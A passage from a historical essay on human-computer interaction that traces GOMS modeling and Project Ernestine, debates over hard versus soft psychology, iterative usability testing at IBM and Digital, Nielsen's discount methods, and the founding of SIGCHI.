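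Kieras also shows how such calculations can correct a designer's intuition. On the Macintosh of the time, users deleted a file by dragging its icon to a picture of a trash can. The physical actions take 3.5 seconds by dragging and 4.8 seconds with a Delete command in a menu, which might seem an obvious improvement but requires an extra movement of the mouse. The menu is faster only when a window covers the trash can, because the user must then move the window first and dragging takes 6.3 seconds. The model doesn't predict how often that happens, so the designer has to find out some other way.

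### From secretaries to managers

The time for a keystroke depends on the typist. Kieras gives 0.12 seconds for an expert, less than half the figure for the average nonsecretary. With the expert's time, the keyboard method in the example is faster than the mouse up to a distance of 18 words instead of seven. A designer using the model therefore has more reason to provide good keyboard commands for secretaries than for managers.

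The PARC researchers changed which of these people they modeled. According to Schirvar, they began with secretaries as typical users, and the data for their first published model came from one secretary. In the group's main book, *The psychology of human-computer interaction* (Card, Moran and Newell, 1983), the secretary appears mostly as an exception, and the standard typing speed is that of the "average non-secretary typist". An illustration in the book shows a bald figure at a Xerox computer with no visible keyboard, although keystrokes were central to the models. The book also distinguishes the user from the operator of a machine: "He does not operate the computer, he communicates with it".

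Schirvar connects this change in the modeled user to a change in Xerox's likely buyers. PARC's computers cost more than an executive could justify spending on a secretary, so Xerox needed managers and professionals to want them. Many male executives saw keyboards as women's equipment. Companies were also beginning to save on clerical wages by having middle managers type their own documents.

The timing fits this explanation, and Schirvar supports it with internal memos and drafts. But the change also had a scientific reason, since the journal's referee had objected that Subject 13 was unrepresentative. Schirvar's evidence suggests that the market influenced whose measurements became the standard, not that it distorted the measurements themselves. Engineers can't easily notice that choice once the number is in a table.

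Some computer scientists distrusted this whole line of work, and in 1981 three of them accused Moran of trying to control people's behavior to improve the computer's performance. Moran acknowledged that a powerful psychology of users "could be used against, as well as for, the user".

### Project Ernestine

The best-known field test of GOMS involved telephone operators, who could not choose their equipment. In the late 1980s NYNEX, the telephone company for New York and most of New England, was considering new workstations for the operators who handled collect calls, credit-card calls and similar requests. The new workstation displayed information faster and eliminated some keystrokes, so the company expected it to shorten calls. NYNEX handled so many calls a year that saving a fraction of a second on each would save a great deal of money.

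Wayne Gray, Bonnie John and Michael Atwood modeled the same kinds of calls on both workstations and published the study in 1993 as Project Ernestine. They based the models of the new workstation on the manufacturer's specifications. An operator listens, types and reads the screen at the same time, so adding up the times for each step would have misled them. They instead used a version of GOMS that treats a call like a construction schedule, in which the longest chain of dependent steps, the critical path, determines when the work ends. If a caller needs four seconds to explain a request and the operator presses two keys meanwhile, eliminating those keystrokes saves no time. The new workstation had eliminated keystrokes at such moments and added one near the end of the call, when nothing else was happening, so the added keystroke made the call longer.

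The models predicted that the average call would take about 3 percent (a little over half a second) longer on the new workstation. NYNEX also ran a four-month trial in which some operators used the new workstation while others kept the old one. Across more than 70,000 calls, the slowdown was about the size predicted. The researchers estimated that the slowdown would cost nearly $2 million a year, and NYNEX did not buy the workstations.

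NYNEX used the models' prediction alongside the user trial when it made its decision, whereas Newell had hoped models would replace such trials. The trial alone would have revealed the slowdown, but the models explained it. Without that explanation, the manufacturer could have argued that the operators only needed more practice, although the trial also provided evidence against this, since performance on the new machine had leveled off after the first month. A manufacturer could also use the models to see which keystrokes to move in the next design.

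### Hard science and soft science

Before the NYNEX study, psychologists had disagreed about whether calculation should be their main contribution to computing. Newell and Card argued in 1985 that it should. They feared that engineers and computer scientists, who were used to calculating, would ignore psychologists who could not. In their view, hard science drives out soft, just as bad money drives out good under Gresham's law. They cited human factors as a warning, and Grudin quotes them as saying that the classical version of that field had "all the earmarks of second-class status". They thought that psychologists would have to provide equations, measured parameters and approximate predictions to avoid that status.

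John Carroll and Robert Campbell, two psychologists at IBM, replied in 1986 with *Softening Up Hard Science*. They called the program unmotivated and severely limited, though they granted that it gave the debate a reference point. *Psychology and the User Interface* (Carroll, 1986), the summary of a talk, gives the criticism in more detail. Carroll argued that Newell and Card underestimated what psychologists already contributed to design and oversimplified the design process so that it had a place for their calculations. He also thought that a field dealing with new technology could not start with precise theory, since psychologists barely had one for chess. He wanted psychologists to start with softer methods, such as collecting users' accounts of critical incidents, to find out what was worth measuring. Fitts and Jones had worked in this order when they collected accounts of pilots' errors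 before recommending experiments.

Newell and Card had anticipated some objections. Carroll, who was hostile to their position, summarizes their answers. They in effect defined psychology as the study of low-level details when answering the objection that their science dealt only with those. They answered the objection that it was too narrow by claiming other people's broader research as part of their vision. They answered the objection that it was too slow for product development by saying that interface technology changed more slowly than people thought.

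Carroll's most damaging objection was that the models assumed users made no errors, although researchers had observed error rates above 30 percent. Whiteside, Archer and colleagues had complained in 1982 that Card's group ignored errors and gave participants practice problems and instructions on how to work. The objection applied less to the mouse study, which reported error rates separately, but its equations also left out failed selections. In ordinary use, an expert who deletes the wrong word must notice the mistake, undo the deletion and start again, which can easily take longer than the 0.9 seconds that separated the two methods in the example.

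Beginners are hard to model for a related reason. In Kieras's example of dragging a file to the trash, an experienced user needs 5.9 seconds, including pauses for thought. A new user, who checks every step, needs 11.9 seconds by Kieras's own operator times, although his guide prints 12.6. Designers can model this difference only if they already know where beginners will hesitate. The model also describes only people who know a correct method, and many beginners don't. Kieras recommends calculating times for both groups, but admits that the model is of little use if one design is better for experienced users and another for beginners.

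Such disagreements were common in the market that opened up in the 1980s. Graphical interfaces, with their icons and menus, attracted people who had never used a computer. Three prominent researchers wrote in 1986 that they would not be surprised if experts were slower with such interfaces than with typed commands. But as Grudin points out, a new customer's first experience mattered more to sales than an expert's speed, and graphical interfaces won. A designer who relied on models of expert performance could have calculated correctly and still chosen the less successful product.

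However, Carroll went too far in calling the hard approach a well-documented failure in interface design. Xerox had already learned from the mouse study what no collection of users' comments could have shown. The study also partly answered the question Carroll wanted researchers to ask, which was when a mouse or a joystick is the better choice. At one centimeter the two were about equally fast, and the mouse's advantage grew with distance. Project Ernestine later showed that a precise model could explain a result that surprised everyone involved. Carroll had also conceded that hard science consolidates "well-worked" areas, and the routines of telephone operators were certainly such an area.

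Newell and Card were partly right about the competition. By Grudin's account, computer scientists replaced psychologists as the leading influence on interaction design in the late 1980s. But hard psychology lost influence along with the soft kind. Interfaces with color, sound, animation and many possible window arrangements varied too much for a comprehensive theory to cover, so designers turned to faster, less exact ways of testing them. PARC itself became known for a different approach, that of the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who studied how people used machines at work.

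Card remained wary of human factors. When he revised the call for papers for the field's main conference in 1986, he emphasized computer science more and cognitive science less. He recalled in 2004 that he had been afraid it "would just become human factors again". Yet the equation behind his most influential experiment came from Fitts, one of the founders of human factors.

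## When behavioral work enters the design process

Card had reason to fear a return to human factors, given how computer companies used that field. In the 1970s, researchers called the study of how people write programs and use computers "software psychology". John Carroll, the IBM psychologist who later opposed Newell and Card, describes two groups in the field. University researchers ran experiments and wrote general guidelines from the results. Human factors specialists in industry tested products that were almost finished, and developers came to regard them as a bureaucratic obstacle. This division suited the "waterfall" model of software development, in which a team settles the requirements, then designs the product, writes the code, and tests it at the end. Psychologists therefore usually contributed either before anyone had a particular product in mind or after the team had made the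 important decisions.

### Why guidelines and final tests had little effect

In *Evaluation, Description and Invention*, Carroll (1988) takes a 1979 experiment as typical of the academic work. Participants studied a program of 26 to 57 lines for 25 minutes and then had 20 minutes to write it out from memory. Some programs were "structured", meaning built from a few standard patterns of sequence, choice and repetition. Others jumped about from line to line. Participants remembered these convoluted programs less well, though only one comparison was statistically significant. The researchers found no difference among the structured styles.

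A software manager could do little with this result. In Carroll's view, it showed the danger of deliberately writing bad programs more than the benefit of writing good ones. Nobody could say whether it held for a program of 5,000 lines, which raises problems of navigation and naming that a short one does not. It also came too late, because programmers had adopted structured programming before the paper appeared. Other studies of the period found no benefit from indenting code, or had conflicting results on whether meaningful variable names help. Carroll suspected that this was because the tasks were small.

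Guidelines drawn from such experiments usually took the form "A is better than B", without a reason, so a designer whose product differed from the one in the experiment could not tell whether the rule still applied. In *Guerrilla HCI*, Nielsen (1994) put the typical collection at about a thousand rules, and thought developers found that many intimidating.

Testing in industry had the opposite weakness. It examined the actual product, but only after the code, the manual and the training all depended on the design. Carroll called this the "evaluation dilemma", because nobody can test a system before it exists, so testing always lags behind development. *How to Design Usable Systems* (Gould, 1995) lists designers' reasons for not changing the design so late, including "too pooped to change it now" and promises that the manual, a telephone hotline or the next release would take care of the problem.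 Clayton Lewis, Gould's colleague at IBM, called this attitude the "peanut butter" theory of usability, because it treated usability as something to spread on at the end.

Carroll was arguing for a different kind of research and chose weak studies to make his point. The mouse experiment at Xerox was also a laboratory comparison on a small task, but it helped the company because it had a theory behind it and came before the product.

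### Testing while the design can still change

The replacement was formative evaluation, in which researchers test a design with users while the developers can still change it. By the mid-1980s several computer companies had groups that worked this way. *Software Usability Engineering* (Good, 1988) describes the routine of one such group at Digital Equipment Corporation, then a large computer maker.

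The work began with visits to customers. Two members of the group watched a person do their ordinary job and asked questions during the work, one talking and the other taking notes. They started with four people or fewer and ideally stopped when further visits taught them little. Such visits could produce results quickly. Gould describes how Dick Granda, an IBM psychologist, spent about two weeks watching customers install large computers. IBM then color-coded the cables and packed each manual with the equipment it described, among other changes, and installation took a fifth as long as before.

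Next the developers built a prototype with simple versions of the most important features, just enough for a person to complete one standard task. The prototype of EVE, a text editor, was ready three weeks after the project began. It had a working keypad but no typed commands, which nobody had fully designed yet. Seven people who had never used a computer tried it, and the developers made minor changes to the keypad.

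Observers often ask people in such tests to think aloud by saying what they are trying to do and what they expect to happen. Timing shows where a person is slow, but their comments can show why. Suppose someone takes three minutes to print a letter. If they say they are looking for a command called "type", the developers know that the command's name is the problem and can change it that afternoon.

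The group then repeated the cycle, and users tested 15 versions of EVE over 21 months. Employees could use early versions for their daily work six months before any customer received one. The developers adopted 59 percent of the 362 suggestions that 75 people made. They adopted 65 percent of those made during the internal trial and 48 percent of those made during the later trial with customers. This fits the idea that early findings have more influence, but customers may also have asked for different or harder changes, and the best ideas may have come first.

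Digital's researchers also recorded which keys people pressed and in what order. In an experimental editor, people went from the down arrow to the left arrow more than twice as often as between any other two arrow keys. The company used these data to arrange the arrow keys on its LK201 keyboard in an upside-down T, now the standard layout, so that three fingers could rest on the three most used keys.

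### A usability target

Developers with a schedule to meet find it harder to ignore a number in the specification than a complaint that beginners find the system confusing. *The 1984 Olympic Message System* (Gould, Boies and colleagues, 1987) gives an example of such a number for a cash register. After 30 minutes of training, a file clerk from a temporary agency should be able to serve a customer in 1.5 minutes, whether the customer pays by cash, check or credit card, and should ask a supervisor no more than 0.3 questions per customer on average. The target states who the user is, how much training they get, what they must do and how well, so an engineer can test whether the system meets it, just as for memory or response time.

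Digital went further and set a range for each target. These are the ones for the first version of VAX NOTES, a program for holding written discussions over a network, with the results that Good reports:

| What the team measured | Worst acceptable | Planned | Best expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that a new user completed in the first 30 minutes of a standard task | 1–2 | 3–4 | 8–10 | 13 |
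| New users' opinion on a questionnaire, from 0 to 100 | 50 | 67 | 83 | 67 |
| Share of reported costly errors that changes to the program would eliminate | 10% | 50% | 100% | 72% |

The last row shows how a behavioral finding became a requirement. The researchers used questionnaires and interviews to collect accounts of serious mistakes people had made with the prototypes. Fitts and Jones had collected pilots' errors in much the same way, but they could only ask the engineering laboratories to review their suggestions. At Digital, the specification committed the developers in advance to dealing with half of whatever errors were found, and anyone could check whether they had.

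Targets can also be too easy. An expert could finish the standard task's 14 steps in three minutes, but the plan required a beginner to complete only three or four of them in half an hour. Good concedes that the levels were too conservative. Good also warns that a product can meet its specification and still be unusable if the engineers who wrote the specification misunderstood what users needed. Since VAX NOTES met or exceeded all three planned levels, its results do not show whether Digital would have delayed a product that fell short.

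### What designers said and what IBM tried

Gould and Lewis published the best-known statement of this approach in 1985. *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace* (2024) calls it the seminal paper for human-centered design. Gould and Lewis gave three principles. Designers should study users and their work from the start, ideally with some users on the design team. They should measure how people perform with early versions, beginning with printed descriptions and manuals. Because nobody gets a design right the first time, they should also expect to find problems, fix them and test again as often as necessary.

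Developers often told Gould and Lewis that all this was obvious, so they asked about 450 system designers and developers to list the steps they would recommend for designing an office system. Only 16 percent mentioned all three principles, 35 percent mentioned one, and 26 percent mentioned none. Cockton (2008) points out in *Revisiting Usability's Three Key Principles* that the respondents had chosen to attend IBM's talks and classes on human factors. They were probably more interested in users than most developers, so the survey may overstate developers' awareness of the principles. But the survey recorded only what came to mind, and people can follow a principle without listing it. Practice looked no better in a 1989 Danish survey cited by Nielsen, in which 21 percent of software developers knew of the thinking-aloud method and 6 percent used it.

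Some designers avoided users even when those users worked nearby. Gould describes a group that was developing a system for a specific list of executives in the same building. The group had never spoken to the executives or seen their offices.

Gould and four colleagues at IBM applied the principles to a whole product, the Olympic Message System, and kept a diary of the result. The system was a voice mail service for the roughly 10,000 athletes and officials at the 1984 Games in Los Angeles. Their families could leave messages from any telephone in the world, and the athletes could listen by pressing telephone keys. The system's prompts and the athletes' printed guide came in 12 languages. The team had about eight months and a fixed deadline.

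In December 1983, before writing any code, the team printed sample dialogues between a caller and the system and showed them to prospective users. The team dropped several features in response to their comments, including one that told senders when a recipient had heard a message. A few weeks later, the team simulated the service on computer terminals, with a researcher reading the prompts aloud, and learned that callers could not cope with four choices in one spoken prompt. When people got stuck, the researchers asked what they wished they knew and based the help messages on their answers. They also put a mock-up of the information kiosk in the laboratory's front hallway and collected comments from hundreds of passersby.

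By April 1984 the team thought the design was excellent. They then installed it at a sports event in California with competitors from 65 countries, and after five days they had a list of 57 things to fix. Delegations from five countries, Japan and Pakistan among them, could not use it at all because of the language. Logging in, which the team had already tested and revised several times, caused much of the trouble:

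| Problem in the April trial | Change for the Olympics |
|---|---|
| Europeans confused their Olympic country code with an international dialing prefix | The prompt asked for the "three-letter Olympic" code |
| New callers waited through a greeting in English and French, and the change of language confused them | The greeting played in English, and callers could press a key for French |
| Some people from the Middle East and East Asia did not know which of their names to enter | The instructions told them to spell it exactly as on their badge, and the guide included a picture |
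| The team had timed the automatic help messages for English, but prompts in other languages were mostly longer | The system began timing the caller's pause when a message ended, not when it began |

All the earlier tests of the login had used English speakers, so repeated testing had improved the design for them but left the other problems in place.

During the Games the service ran around the clock for four weeks and never went down entirely. Forty percent of the athletes and officials used it, and it handled about 43,000 calls, roughly one a minute. Gould and colleagues conclude that the principles were necessary but not sufficient for this success. They also credit a dominant leader, exceptional support from IBM and the excitement of the Olympics. They admit that one project without a comparison cannot show that their method is better than another, and that they set no numerical targets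 at the outset, contrary to their own advice.

How the work was organized probably mattered as much as the principles. The people who ran the tests also controlled the prompts, the guides and the kiosks, so they could change them without having to persuade another department. They revised the athletes' guide more than 200 times, and they had built the software so that they could edit the prompts without touching the rest of the code. Having human factors specialists on a project was evidently not enough, since Gould and colleagues report that other IBM projects had them in important positions and still did not follow the principles.

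Measurement unexpectedly helped when powerful people proposed rewriting the guide, which happened more than once. The team invited each of them to test the new version on about 25 users and compare the results with the existing guide's, and found that people then had more respect for the existing guide.

Cockton doubts that measurement belongs among the principles. Gould's earlier project at IBM began as a dictation system for traveling executives, and the team discovered that sending spoken messages was the valuable part only when people used a prototype. They would not have learned this from a numerical target. Cockton thinks Gould's published examples support a simpler rule, "ask, watch, listen and fix." The Olympic project mostly supports this, since its team found the 57 problems by watching people fail. But the team also needed a count, because watching does not settle a dispute with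 a senior manager who prefers another design.

### Cheaper methods and what they miss

Few teams had IBM's resources. In 1988 an article in a leading computing journal estimated the cost of adding human factors work to a software project at $128,330, several times the usability budget of most smaller companies. Nielsen thought such figures, and the elaborate studies researchers published, led many developers to do no testing. He reduced the estimate to $65,330, mostly by doing without a video laboratory, building prototypes with free software and testing three people at a time instead of five.

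Nielsen called his approach discount usability engineering. It consists of three methods:

- Scenarios, which are prototypes so small that they work only if the user follows a planned path. A paper sketch is enough.
- Simplified thinking aloud, in which a developer watches a few people and takes notes instead of analyzing video.
- Heuristic evaluation, in which several people separately inspect the design against about ten general principles.

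The case for a few test users rests on simple probability. If each user has a chance p of running into a certain problem, the chance that at least one of n users will reveal it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each user has a 30 percent chance of revealing a problem, three users will reveal it 66 percent of the time and five users 83 percent. Each additional user adds less, so a team does better to fix what it has found and test the next version. But if the chance is 10 percent, five users will reveal the problem only 41 percent of the time. No number of users will reveal a problem if none of them belong to the group that has it. IBM's English-speaking participants, for example, could not have revealed what confused the delegation from Oman.

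Nielsen tested the approach on a bank's account statements. He went through seven redesigns in about 90 hours, trying most versions on a single person. In a later experiment, 38 students each tested the original and the final version on four people, without knowing which was which. Readers of the new statement answered 76 percent of the questions about it correctly, compared with 56 percent for the old one. They were not significantly faster or more satisfied, but Nielsen had not aimed to improve either. He notes that designers risk neglecting qualities for which they set no target.

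Such tests can be useful even when they are too small to produce statistically significant results. Nielsen argued that a developer who has to choose between two designs should use even an uncertain result, since the alternative is tossing a coin. He misstated what significance means, treating a 20 percent level as a 20 percent chance of being wrong, when it is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the designs were equally good. His advice is still sound when a wrong choice would do little harm and the team will test again, but it is a poor guide when a rare error could injure someone.

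The more serious problem is that evaluators disagree. After their tests, 68 percent of the 38 students recommended the new statement, 16 percent the old one, and 16 percent neither. They agreed more than a second group, who judged the statements without testing them and split evenly. But two testers picked at random would have given the same recommendation only about half the time, even though they were choosing between just two designs. Agreement can be lower still when evaluators have to find the problems themselves. In 2001 Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen reviewed 11 studies in which several people evaluated the same system by the same method. On average, the problems that two evaluators both found made up between 5 and 65 percent of all the problems that either found, depending on the study. Experienced evaluators disagreed too, not just novices.

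Nielsen recommended using several evaluators because he knew that different people find different problems. Cockton and Woolrych (2002) still thought that discount methods could discredit the whole field. A developer who spends a week fixing a problem that no real user has will be slower to believe the next report. Practitioners do seem to have cared about the quality of the information they got. For *Getting Usability Used*, Nielsen surveyed people seven to eight months after a course on inspection methods and found that they had made most use of the methods they thought gave the best information. However, people may also think better of a method because they have used it.

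The disagreement matters less when testing is repeated during design than when it happens once, just before release. A team that evaluates six successive versions has several chances to catch what one evaluator missed, and it can drop a mistaken change after the next round. A company that buys one inexpensive test at the end can do neither, and its developers have the same reasons to resist the findings as developers had in the 1970s.

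## Commercial demand and a home in computer science

The usability groups at IBM and Digital were part of a wider change. Around 1980, computer and telephone companies began to hire more experimental psychologists, and by the end of 1983 these psychologists had a professional society and a conference that drew about a thousand people. Within a few more years, computer scientists were leading the field. The companies' reasons for hiring psychologists help explain both developments.

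### Customers who could refuse

Grudin attributes the hiring to discretionary use, meaning use by people who are free to refuse. In the first decades of computing, most people who handled a computer did so because it was their job, and if the machine was difficult, their employer trained them. Most programmers never touched one. After becoming a programmer at Wang Laboratories in 1973, Grudin worked for two years without seeing the computer. He wrote his programs on paper, a secretary sent the sheets out to be punched onto cards, a van took the cards 20 miles to a computer center, and he got a printout that day or the next.

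Computer prices then fell, and between 1981 and 1984 the IBM PC, the Xerox Star, the Apple Lisa and the Macintosh went on sale. Companies began selling software to people who had little or no training and didn't have to use it. Earlier customers could also turn down a product, but they were not always the people who would use it. When an airline bought a reservation system, its managers chose it and its clerks did the typing, so the manufacturer heard about the clerks' troubles only if the managers cared about them. Someone who bought a word processor for their own desk was both buyer and user, and could always go back to the typewriter.

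Some people saw the change coming. John Bennett predicted in 1979 that discretionary use would lead to more emphasis on usability. Shneiderman's *Human Factors Experiments in Designing Interactive Systems* argued at about the same time that designers could no longer rely on intuition when "millions of diverse people" would use their systems. His *Putting the human factor into systems development* (1981) warned of "computer shock" and "terminal terror" among novices, which designers would have to prevent because nobody could cure them. Shneiderman was recommending his own kind of research, but he did so before most of the new machines had reached the market.

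The most direct testimony about a company's motives comes from John Thomas of IBM, who told Grudin in 2003 that people there had feared the market might be limited to "the number of people who could program complex systems". They wanted to find ways for everyone else to do the equivalent of programming. Thomas was recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and he describes customers who were unable, rather than unwilling, to use a computer. The effect on sales is much the same, because a company can't require its customers to take a training course.

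AT&T allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Until its breakup on 1 January 1984, it was a telephone monopoly, so its customers and employees had little choice of technology. Its research division, Bell Laboratories, used human factors mainly to improve training and efficiency. After the breakup, customers could choose, and according to Grudin, the telephone companies broadened their research on users in response.

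Discretionary use explains why the hiring expanded better than it explains how it began. Some companies wanted psychologists before ordinary people could buy computers, either to make employees more efficient or, in Xerox's case, to prepare for a market that did not yet exist. John Gould had been publishing human factors research at IBM since the late 1960s, and Xerox started its psychology project in 1974. Tom Landauer was already leading a group of psychologists at Bell Laboratories in 1980, when the monopoly was intact. University posts in psychology had also become scarce, which probably made psychologists easier to hire.

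Schirvar raises a different difficulty. A person's freedom to refuse depended on rank. An employer could require a secretary to learn complicated office machinery. The middle managers whom Xerox came to see as its users had more say, but they weren't entirely free either, because their companies wanted to save on clerical wages. Grudin's commercial argument still holds, but in a more specific form. Manufacturers had most reason to study the convenience of people whose reluctance could cost them a sale, and in an office those people were seldom the typists, 97 percent of whom were women.

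### What Licklider's money paid for

Another possible explanation is patronage. Joseph Licklider, a psychologist, controlled a large share of American spending on computer research in the early 1960s, and historians often treat him as a founder of HCI. His interest came partly from keeping a record of his own work, which led him to conclude that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on essentially clerical tasks he had to do before he could think. In a 1960 paper on "man-computer symbiosis", he proposed that computers do this routine work while people set the goals and judged the results. He expected this partnership to be useful until machines could think for themselves, which he said might take 10 years or 500.

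From 1962 to 1964 Licklider directed the computing office of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Department of Defense. MIT's Project MAC, which began in 1963, initially received about $13 million a year in 2012 dollars. The office also began to support Douglas Engelbart's laboratory in 1963, and Licklider's successor, Ivan Sutherland, funded it too. Several of Engelbart's staff later moved to Xerox, including William English, who brought his knowledge of the mouse. ARPA also sponsored artificial intelligence research at Carnegie Mellon, and Allen Newell and his students came to Xerox from that university.

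So public money supported much of the technology and some of the people, but it did much less to create jobs for psychologists who studied users. Licklider was a psychologist, but he mainly supported computer science, especially artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, recalled that its founders had set it up "as a branch of computer science and not as a branch of psychology". The hiring of around 1980 also came sixteen years after Licklider left the office.

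In 1976 Licklider spoke at a workshop in Pittsburgh on user-oriented design for interactive graphics, and predicted that graphics would bring computers into the lives of very many people. Thomas Moran of Xerox and several other future leaders of HCI attended. According to Grudin, nobody cited the 150-page proceedings, and nobody held another conference on user-oriented design until 1981. The participants had the right idea and a famous speaker, but the workshop seems to have had little influence because few people could yet afford a computer with graphics. When HCI researchers held their own conference in 1983, the 58 papers contained 633 references, none to Engelbart or Sutherland. The psychologists discovered these pioneers later and claimed them as founders, which gave the young field some respectability.

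A patron can also misjudge what users will put up with, because the patron is usually not one of them. Engelbart believed people should be willing to master a difficult interface if it gave them enough power. ARPA was impressed by his 1968 demonstration and installed his system, but found it too hard to use, which contributed to his loss of funding. Decades later, military officers liked systems that understood speech, but lost interest when they had to operate them. A researcher who worked with such users reported in 2003 that they generally refused any system that required speech recognition.

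The later pattern of American public funding also counts against patronage as the main cause. The National Science Foundation had a program called Human-Computer Interaction, but its managers favored speech, language and, later, direct links between brain and computer. In 2003 a review committee looked at a random sample of the program's grants and found none held by prominent members of the HCI conference community. Companies had largely paid for that community's growth. Licklider's most lasting contribution to HCI may have been indirect. His office's money was crucial in creating university computer science departments, where the field later settled.

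### Gaithersburg and the founding of SIGCHI

By 1980 several groups were working on similar questions, but they had no society of their own. A number of cognitive psychologists had joined Gould at IBM, which had recently decided to sell software as a product in its own right. John Whiteside led a group at Digital, and Donald Norman led one at the University of California, San Diego. Phil Barnard led another in Cambridge at the Applied Psychology Unit, which had worked on aircraft and armored vehicles during the war and now received money from IBM and British Telecom.

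They took over an existing organization. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, had a special interest group on social and behavioral computing (SIGSOC), whose newsletter dated from 1969. In *SIGCHI: The Early Years*, Borman recalls that she and others lobbied from 1978 to 1982 to rename it for the interaction of people and computers. Demand within the profession was therefore growing before IBM launched its PC.

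The meeting that settled the matter came about partly because the association's Washington chapter wanted to reduce a $10,000 surplus. As Pemberton recounts in *The SIGCHI Bulletin*, it put up $2,000 for a conference on human factors, and the organizers expected about 250 people. More than 900 came to Gaithersburg, Maryland, in March 1982, and the nonprofit chapter got back close to $100,000, which caused it "an enormous headache". Government also had a part. SIGCHI's *CHI Conference History* lists an institute of the National Bureau of Standards as the other sponsor and an employee of the Central Intelligence Agency as the chair.

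Three months later SIGSOC became SIGCHI, the Special Interest Group on Computer-Human Interaction. Its first conference under the new name, CHI '83, drew about 1,050 people to Boston that December. Half of the papers came from eight laboratories, and psychologists employed by companies dominated the program. The field therefore depended on a few employers' budgets, but it could also agree quickly on what to study. The psychologist Thomas Green called text editors "the white rats of HCI" because so many researchers studied text editing.

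Attendance grew to 1,647 in 1989 and about 2,600 in 1992. People from industry continued to run much of the program. At nine of the 11 main conferences from 1983 to 1994, at least one technical program chair worked for a company or an industrial research consortium.

### The break with human factors

At first, HCI and human factors researchers cooperated. The Human Factors Society cosponsored CHI '83, its president taught a tutorial on the opening day, and its members included the program chair, Richard Pew, and several of the program committee. The society never cosponsored the conference again. Its researchers soon stopped serving on the program committee, and most HCI researchers who had published in human factors journals began to publish elsewhere. The society later found that surprisingly few members of its computer group had also joined SIGCHI.

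One reason HCI separated from human factors was Card and Newell's low opinion of the older field. Card feared its influence, and as chair of the technical program in 1986 he rewrote the call for papers to stress computer science. That call cannot have changed the field by itself, and the separation had already begun. In 1984, the Human Factors Group at IBM's main research center had faded away while a new User Interface Institute took shape. Grudin, who thought HCI had something to learn from human factors, began calling himself a human factors engineer in protest, which he describes as "a futile gesture".

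Other reasons were less personal. Most of the psychologists in HCI had turned to computers after finishing their degrees and did not know the human factors literature. The two fields also had different customers. Human factors researchers worked largely for the military, aviation, government agencies and telephone companies, which assigned equipment to their staff and trained them to use it. A second saved on each transaction mattered to a company like NYNEX, but a person writing an occasional letter at home would not notice it. HCI researchers concentrated on beginners because the number of new users grew every year.

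Each choice made sense for the people who paid for the research, but together they left a large area of computer use outside HCI. Staff at airlines, banks and government agencies used databases all day. Yet Grudin counts only three studies of database use at the HCI conferences in a decade, all of them on novice or casual users. The split also separated the people who built models of expert performance from the field that studied experts.

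### Graphical interfaces and the arrival of computer scientists

The psychologists had organized much of their early research around typed commands. According to dblp's *CHI 1982*, the proceedings of the Gaithersburg meeting open with four papers on how people learn, remember or label commands. The subject suited them because users had to remember whether to type "delete", "remove" or something else, and psychologists had long experience with experiments on memory for words. Designers could apply the findings directly by choosing names that people were more likely to recall.

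Graphical interfaces removed much of the problem, because people could recognize the right command in a menu instead of having to recall it. The ideas behind such interfaces were about 20 years old by then, but as Grudin explains in *Information Science and Human-Computer Interaction*, affordable computers had no memory or processing power to spare for them until the mid-1980s. The Macintosh sold poorly after its launch in 1984 but succeeded once Apple quadrupled its memory. Research on command names stopped soon afterward. Grudin had worked on the subject with Barnard, whose paper was the first in the Gaithersburg proceedings, and found it depressing that nobody would build on their work. He thought that people in their position had to decide whether they were psychologists or computer professionals, and Barnard remained a psychologist.

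The speed of this change made it especially damaging to theory. Barnard, Grudin and others had hoped that work on commands would lead to a general psychological account of how people use computers. Such an account needs years of connected experiments, and the interface changed before they could finish them. Studies of text editing and programming also faded from the conferences.

But the theory had a weakness that better timing would not have fixed. Companies had hired psychologists because customers were free to choose, and they wanted to know what those customers would choose. The most precise psychological models instead predicted how fast an expert would work. In a study published in 1984, Grudin and Allan MacLean showed that people sometimes prefer a slower interface, for its looks or for other reasons, even when they know the faster one well. A senior colleague who worked on models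 of expert efficiency had asked them not to publish it, arguing that "the larger enterprise" could matter more than a small study. Laboratory experiments had a similar limitation. Participants follow instructions in return for payment, so they are a reasonable stand-in for employees but a poor one for shoppers.

In the late 1980s, computer scientists entered HCI in large numbers from graphics, software engineering and artificial intelligence. They could build the new interfaces as well as test them. Conference papers turned to technical subjects such as user interface management systems, which help programmers build and control an interface. Many computer science departments added HCI to their courses.

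### Absorbed or displaced

Psychologists and their colleagues in SIGCHI had worked for this outcome. In interviews for Pemberton's *SIGCHI: The Later Years* (1996), the group's former leaders describe trying to win acceptance within computer science. Austin Henderson of Xerox, who became a co-chair in 1988, found the group uncertain of its place in the association and wanted to push HCI into the mainstream of computer science. Peter Polson, a later co-chair, thought it needed a journal that computer science departments would respect. The members argued for about three years over whether to start one and agreed in 1991. The journal launched in 1994.

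This supports the view that computer science absorbed psychology because psychology had succeeded. Psychologists also kept important positions. Norman co-chaired SIGCHI from 1985 to 1987, and psychologists chaired or co-chaired the technical program of at least four of the ten conferences from 1985 to 1994: Card in 1986, John Carroll in 1987, Whiteside in 1990 and Landauer in 1994. One of their methods, thinking aloud, which Newell and Herbert Simon had developed to study problem solving, became perhaps the most widely used method in HCI.

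The opposite view, that psychologists lost control of the agenda, is more convincing when applied to the topics the field studied. Program chairs can choose among submitted papers, but they can't make researchers keep studying a subject that new products have made obsolete. By the 1990s few people expected psychological theory to guide interface design as a whole, and the early conferences' main topics had disappeared. As part of computer science, SIGCHI also adopted the American practice of presenting finished work at selective conferences, and it generally accepted only 20 to 25 percent of submissions. Grudin thinks these low rates weakened the link with practitioners, who had fewer papers accepted and attended less. Acceptance by computer scientists also didn't bring recognition everywhere. A 1994 *Harvard Business Review* article on usability didn't mention the SIGCHI community and described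 user-centered design as "still in its infancy".

Psychology kept a place in the field but no longer set its direction. Psychologists lost their main subject when companies changed the interface, and they had no equally good theory of what customers who were free to choose would want next. This explains the change better than a takeover by computer scientists does. Commercial demand had given psychologists jobs without committing companies to their theories, and it later brought in other people. Visual designers gained influence from the mid-1990s, as companies competed on appearance and enjoyment. Schirvar describes how methods from anthropology and sociology also displaced much of the psychological approach, so psychologists' loss was not a loss for behavioral scientists as a whole.

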